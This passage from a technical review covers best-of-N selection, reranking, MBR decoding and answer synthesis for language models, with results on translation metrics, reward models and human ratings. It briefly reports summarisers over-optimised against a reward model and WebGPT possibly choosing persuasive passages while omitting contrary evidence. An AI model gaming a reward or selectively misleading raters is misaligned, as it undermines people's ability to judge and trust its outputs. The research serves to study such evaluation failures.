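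A model that writes a new answer from the candidates, or fuser, can follow a wrong majority. Such a majority can form even in a large pool because samples from one model, or from models with similar training data, often share a misconception. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses the term "confabulation consensus" for cases in which many agents reach the same wrong answer by similar reasoning. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof by Estornell and Liu that voting can systematically lock in wrong answers when errors are highly correlated. Unlike a vote, a fuser can examine the candidates' reasoning, but it may still adopt a wrong answer when most of them make similar arguments for it.

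The results of Jayalath and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often synthesis repeats a wrong majority answer. With Qwen, the majority answer was wrong on about 19% of the MATH-500 questions. Synthesis differed from the majority on only 4.8% of all questions, so it must have repeated the wrong majority answer on at least 14% of all questions, or about three quarters of those where the majority was wrong. For Gemma, the same calculation gives at least 72%. Some of these questions had no correct candidate, so selection would have failed on them too.

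Synthesis can also lose a correct answer that only a few candidates contain. In *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025), several teams of AI agents attempted the same tasks, and a language model read their logs and wrote the final answer. This method did better than majority vote in many cases and never did worse. It still solved fewer tasks than oracle selection, which the paper attributes partly to reasoning errors that are hard to detect in long logs.

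Repeated synthesis can either spread a rare correct answer or eliminate it. Suppose one of 16 solutions is correct, and the program draws 16 groups of four. Each group has a one in four chance of containing the correct solution, so on average four groups do. If the model adopts it in a fraction r of those groups, and other groups never produce a correct solution, then

expected number of correct solutions in the next pool = 4r

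The correct answer tends to spread if r is above 25% and to die out if r is below 25%. Even at r = 50%, the next pool has a 12% chance of containing no correct solution, and at r = 10% the chance is 67%.

Venkatraman and colleagues measured this loss by tracking pool coverage from round to round. Coverage stayed fairly stable in competition maths but fell by 6% to 8% on LiveCodeBench. Single-solution accuracy on LiveCodeBench still rose from 49.6% to 56.7%, but it can't exceed pool coverage, so lost solutions limit what further rounds can achieve. A developer with reliable tests for the code should therefore run them on the first pool as well as the last.

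The remaining error is joining claims that can't all be true, as in the spliced sentences about Marie Curie's prizes. A fuser takes whole answers as input, so it can match 1903 with physics and 1911 with chemistry. Splitting answers into separate claims makes this harder, because "the prize was in 1911" and "the prize was for physics" may both have plenty of support when the candidates describe different prizes. The prompt can also encourage the error. For HealthBench, Jayalath and colleagues told the model to "preserve all key insights" from the candidates. If one candidate assumes the patient is an adult and another assumes a child, an answer that keeps both recommendations could be dangerous.

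The measures used in these experiments can't show how often this error occurs. Checking the final answer reveals a contradiction only if it changes the result, and a win rate combines accuracy with style and completeness. To measure the error rate, someone would have to check the claims in each fused answer against each other and against the candidates they came from.

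## Human ratings and error audits of selected text

Human ratings are the most direct way to tell whether selection improved a text, and targeted audits can count one kind of error at a time. Both cost much more than automatic scoring, so the samples are small. Most studies are of machine translation.

### Why held-out scorers are not enough

Neural metrics often share errors because their training data is similar. COMET and BLEURT start from different pretrained language models, but both are trained to predict the same kind of human rating. COMET-QE is even closer to COMET because it is the quality-estimation version of the same metric.

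A held-out metric's score can rise without any improvement in quality if the metric shares errors with the one used for selection. Suppose 100 candidates are equally good, and two metrics have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Selecting the candidate that scores highest on one metric raises the score on that metric by 2.5 points on average and the score on the other by 1.5 points, even though the text is no better.

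*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* compares automatic scores with human ratings. For English–Russian, the researchers drew 200 translations per sentence, or 50 for minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. Annotators rated the selected translations from 1 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (perfect translation). In a second study, expert annotators marked individual errors.

| Selection method | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU | Human rating | Critical errors |
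|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, no reranker | 0.536 | 0.695 | 23.9 | 3.62 | 49 |
| COMET-QE | 0.621 | 0.713 | 20.3 | 3.25 | 80 |
| Tuned mix of metrics | 0.644 | 0.724 | 22.4 | 3.65 | 45 |
| MBR with COMET | 0.624 | 0.709 | 23.7 | 3.66 | 40 |
| Tuned mix, then MBR | 0.674 | 0.724 | 23.2 | 3.72 | 45 |

The tuned mix is a weighted sum of four QE metrics and the translation model's log probability. The researchers chose the weights that gave the highest COMET score on a separate set of sentences.

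Selecting with COMET-QE alone raised both COMET and BLEURT, even though the selection didn't use BLEURT. But annotators rated the translations lower, and the experts found many more critical errors. Human ratings also fell on the three other test sets, though by only 0.01 on one of them.

BLEU fell, but a drop in BLEU isn't a reliable warning either. It also fell for the tuned mix, whose translations had significantly better error scores than those from beam search in the experts' study.

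Kovacs and colleagues found the same problem with a newer translator, Gemini 1.0 Pro. When MetricX-QE selected from 128 samples, scores improved on six other neural metrics from the MetricX and COMET families, but human raters judged the translations worse than greedy ones. BLEURT scores fell, which matched the human ratings in this case but not for COMET-QE. This inconsistency weakens the evidence for QE-fusion, which depends largely on a gain in BLEURT.

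### Human preference as N grows

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues measured how human preference changes with pool size, using pools of up to 2,048 summaries and several rerankers, including ROUGE. Human preference peaked at a smaller pool size with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower level.

ROUGE probably stopped helping because it couldn't distinguish good summaries from better ones. It matched human choices about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only to imitate human-written ones. On summaries from the better models trained with human feedback, it matched them about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The reward models still matched human choices on those summaries 62% of the time.

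The clearest overfitting in the same study came from reinforcement learning. As Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers harder against an early reward model, people first liked the summaries more and then less. Eventually, people liked the summaries less when the reward model predicted they would like them more. One of these summarisers reached a KL divergence of 250, while the limit for best-of-N with 2,048 candidates is about 6.6. The decline is therefore weak evidence about what best-of-N does at practical pool sizes.

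Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected human ratings of paragraph-length answers in *WebGPT*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web through a text-based browser, quote passages and write an answer with references. A reward model trained on about 16,000 human comparisons selected the highest-scoring of 64 attempts. Raters preferred the selected answer to a single unselected one 68% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit. The figure for reinforcement learning against a reward model was 58%.

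By the reward model's scores, the best of 64 answers would beat a fresh one about 98% of the time. The difference between 98% and 68% comes partly from the reward model's errors and partly from disagreement among people. In the summarisation study, even the researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of pairs, so a perfect reranker couldn't have come close to 100%.

Nakano and colleagues also trained a second reward model on separate data and used it as a held-out scorer. It predicted human preference well for best-of-N with up to 64 answers. Held-out scorers can therefore work under moderate selection pressure, but researchers have to compare them with human judgments to know when they do.

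Raters were told to consider factual accuracy, coherence and usefulness together, so the 68% doesn't show that the selected answers contained fewer false statements. A separate test used TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions. People marked 75% of the best-of-64 answers as true and 54% as both true and informative. Ordinary GPT-3 scored lower, but it had no web browser, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

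### Fluency and accuracy in translation

Earlier translation studies had mostly found that people preferred MBR to ordinary decoding. Some also compared metrics for use in MBR. In *RMBR* (2022), for example, three annotators ranked four translations of each of 500 German sentences, and MBR with COMET came first.

Kovacs and colleagues found no general benefit from selecting with a single metric. Raters marked the errors in every version of 400 text segments in each of six language pairs. The errors added up to a score from 0 to 25, where lower is better. The same rater judged all versions of a segment, which makes the comparison fairer, but no second rater checked the result.

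None of the eight single metrics they tested gave a general improvement over greedy decoding. In four cases, the selected translations were significantly worse:

- MetricX from Chinese into English;
- MetricX-QE from English into Malayalam;
- IndicCOMET, a metric for Indian languages, from English into Malayalam;
- AfriCOMET-QE, a metric for African languages, from English into Swahili.

Accuracy fell in most language pairs, while fluency generally improved in languages with plenty of training data. The table shows this pattern for user reviews translated from Chinese into English.

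| Selection method | Fluency errors | Accuracy errors | Other errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.51 | 1.23 | 0.54 | 2.28 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.22 | 2.36 | 0.35 | 2.93 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.18 | 2.20 | 0.33 | 2.71 |
| MBR with XCOMET-XXL | 0.23 | 2.24 | 0.36 | 2.83 |
| Average rank over several metrics | 0.34 | 1.35 | 0.36 | 2.06 |
| QE filter, then MBR with several metrics | 0.22 | 1.46 | 0.32 | 2.01 |

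The three single metrics cut fluency errors by more than half but nearly doubled accuracy errors. In user reviews translated from English into German, however, MBR with MetricX reduced accuracy errors from 2.32 to 0.89.

One of the Chinese sentences says that a seller hasn't shipped an item yet but can do so in the afternoon. MBR with MetricX chose a translation saying that the item wasn't in stock. XCOMET-XXL gave this translation a perfect 1.000 and the greedy translation 0.999. CometKiwi gave the MBR translation a lower score than the greedy one, 0.70 compared with 0.83.

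Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MetricX favors such errors because it compares candidates with each other and not with the source, so a fluent mistake that appears in many candidates scores higher. This can't be the whole explanation, because MetricX-QE uses the source and had almost as many accuracy errors in the table.

They also suggest why their results differ from earlier ones. Raters judged Gemini's greedy translations better than the professional reference translations in all six language pairs. If a model already translates fluently, selection adds less fluency, and the loss of accuracy can outweigh that gain.

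### Combining metrics

Kovacs and colleagues got better results by combining metrics. In the simplest version, each metric ranks all 128 candidates, and the system returns the one with the best average rank. This makes one metric's mistake less likely to decide the result. For example, a candidate that comes first on two metrics and 61st on a third has an average rank of 21, so it loses to a candidate that comes fifth on all three.

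The best combination used the metrics whose licences allow commercial use, including BLEU, chrF and neural metrics. Its translations were significantly better than greedy ones overall, and raters scored them best in five of the six language pairs, all except English–Hindi.

This is the strongest human evidence here that a better reranker can select better text from a large pool. It's more convincing than a rise in a held-out metric because the raters also found where single metrics had failed. But it comes from one 2023 translation system and a fixed pool of 128 candidates, so it doesn't show what happens at larger N.

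Running every metric on every pair of candidates takes a lot of computation. A faster version first uses QE metrics to keep the top 32 candidates and then applies MBR to those, which reduces the number of pairs for each metric from about 16,000 to about 1,000. In the Chinese reviews, one such version did about as well as the average rank.

### Wrong numbers and names

An overall rating can hide a serious factual error in an otherwise good translation. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for errors that COMET tends to miss. They drew 100 samples for each of about 1,000 sentences in each direction between German and English, then applied MBR decoding to these pools with different metrics.

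In one case, MBR with COMET chose a translation in which a musician left his band in 1980 instead of 1970. It sometimes chose a translation with a wrong number even when most of the candidates had the right one.

To measure how common this was, a program compared the numbers in each translation with those in the source. Amrhein and Sennrich checked the mismatches by hand, because a correct translation can turn "3 pm" into "15:00". For people's names, the program compared the translation with a human reference. The table shows the share of numbers that were actually wrong and how closely the names matched, from 0 to 100 (higher is better).

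| Selection method | Wrong numbers | Name match, German–English | Name match, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBR with BLEU | 4.4% | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 4.6% | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET (2020) | 7.2% | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET (2021) | 16.6% | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| Beam search | not checked by hand | 71.6 | 70.0 |

All the MBR methods selected from the same kind of pool, so the differences between them come from the metric. Selecting with the 2021 version of COMET produced almost four times as many wrong numbers as selecting with BLEU. Beam search did best on names, and also on numbers in the automatic comparison. Some of the harm therefore comes from unrestricted sampling, which puts more of these errors into the pool.

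COMET had done much better in an earlier test at WMT 2021, where it mostly scored a correct translation above a copy with changed numbers. That test is easier because the two versions differ only in their numbers. Suppose a metric deducts 1 point for a wrong number and 3 points for awkward wording. It will always score the translation with the right number higher when everything else is equal, but it will score a smooth translation with a wrong number above a correct but awkward one.

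The same limit applies to a test by Stiennon and colleagues, who edited summaries to swap the roles of the people in them, so that the wrong person was described as doing something. Their larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. This shows that the model could detect the error, but not that it would avoid it when choosing among hundreds of summaries that differ in many ways.

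Amrhein and Sennrich tried to correct COMET by retraining it on artificial examples of these errors. The name match from English into German rose from 54.2 to 60.5, still below the results for BLEU and chrF++. A developer who cares about particular facts may do better to check them separately, for example by comparing the numbers with the source, than to rely on the metric's overall score.

### Rerankers tested against human scores

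Shared metric errors also affect competitions. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn that their automatic ranking may favour systems that use QE reranking or MBR, and say that the official human ranking will replace it. Their warning is a reason to distrust the automatic ranking, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many places such systems gain.

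The official results in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) cover 60 systems and include human judgements for half of the 30 language pairs. For most of these pairs, professional annotators marked the errors in each translation and gave it a score.

Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, used those human scores to test rerankers. For about 200 paragraphs in each of two language pairs, each reranker ranked eight translations by different systems. QE metrics scored each translation separately. Language models compared every pair twice, once in each order, and the translation with the most wins ranked first.

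The table shows how often the reranker's first choice also had the highest human score. The language models in the table answered without reasoning first.

| Reranker | English–Chinese | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| CometKiwi-22 | 15.2% | 11.0% |
| MetricX-24, largest version | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.7% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.2% | 36.0% |

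The language models were clearly better than the metrics for Russian. For Chinese, their advantage in finding the best translation was small enough to be due to chance, but they were much better at ranking all eight translations. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a rank correlation of 22.4 and the best metric had 5.2, where 100 would be perfect agreement with people.

The metrics did poorly here but may still be useful on other pools. Many of the translations came from leading systems and were probably close in quality. Some of those systems may also have selected their output with similar metrics, which would leave little room for another metric to improve the selection. Noise in the human scores also makes the best translation harder to identify with any reranker.

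As in Ugan and colleagues' experiments, the order of the candidates affected pairwise verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave inconsistent verdicts on 51% of the Chinese pairs when the order changed, compared with 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Judging each pair in both orders cancels some of this bias but takes 56 calls for a pool of eight candidates.

Wu and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the reranker for their own competition entry. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each wrote eight successive versions of a translation. The reranker picked the best version from each model and then chose between those two. It therefore mostly compared revisions by the same model, which may be harder to tell apart than the translations by different systems in the test. Wu and colleagues report no human ratings of the translations it selected.

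### Human evidence on spliced and synthesised text

There is much less human evidence on systems that build new candidates. At WMT23, the 2023 round of the translation competition, raters gave translations modified by the genetic algorithm slightly higher scores than the unmodified submissions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. These ratings are compatible with a small improvement but don't establish one, although *Thesis proposal* (Jon, 2024) describes the algorithm as a successful way to improve translation quality.

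The human ratings show that the nonsense from the most extreme runs isn't typical of the method. The competition entry was meant to produce good translations, while those runs optimised one metric very hard and exposed its faults.

For other methods, the evidence depends on which outcome matters. The table shows the most direct checks in the experiments on each approach.

| Outcome | Selection | Splicing | Synthesis |
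|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Human error marking in translation | Automatic grammar checks | No separate human rating |
| Factual accuracy | Human error marking, plus audits of numbers and names | Manual inspection without an error rate | Automatic checks of final answers |
| Overall preference | Human ratings of summaries, long answers and translations | Human ratings at WMT23 | Comparisons by a language model |

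The lack of an accuracy audit matters most for splicing, which can mismatch names and numbers, as in the Curie example. COMET is poor at detecting such errors, and QE-fusion uses CometKiwi, a metric from the same family, to reject bad combinations.

Khairi et al. and Jayalath et al. both found gains from synthesis on open-ended answers, but GPT-4o judged those answers, and its judgements may not match human preference.

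Asking people which answer they prefer would not show whether it is accurate. Nakano and colleagues found that raters had difficulty spotting subtle hallucinations. WebGPT's false statements were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining information from its sources. A model that combines several candidates can be expected to make the same kinds of mistakes. WebGPT's references made these mistakes easier to find, because a rater could compare each claim with the quoted passage. The answer could still be unfair, because the model could choose passages that raters would find convincing and leave out contrary evidence.
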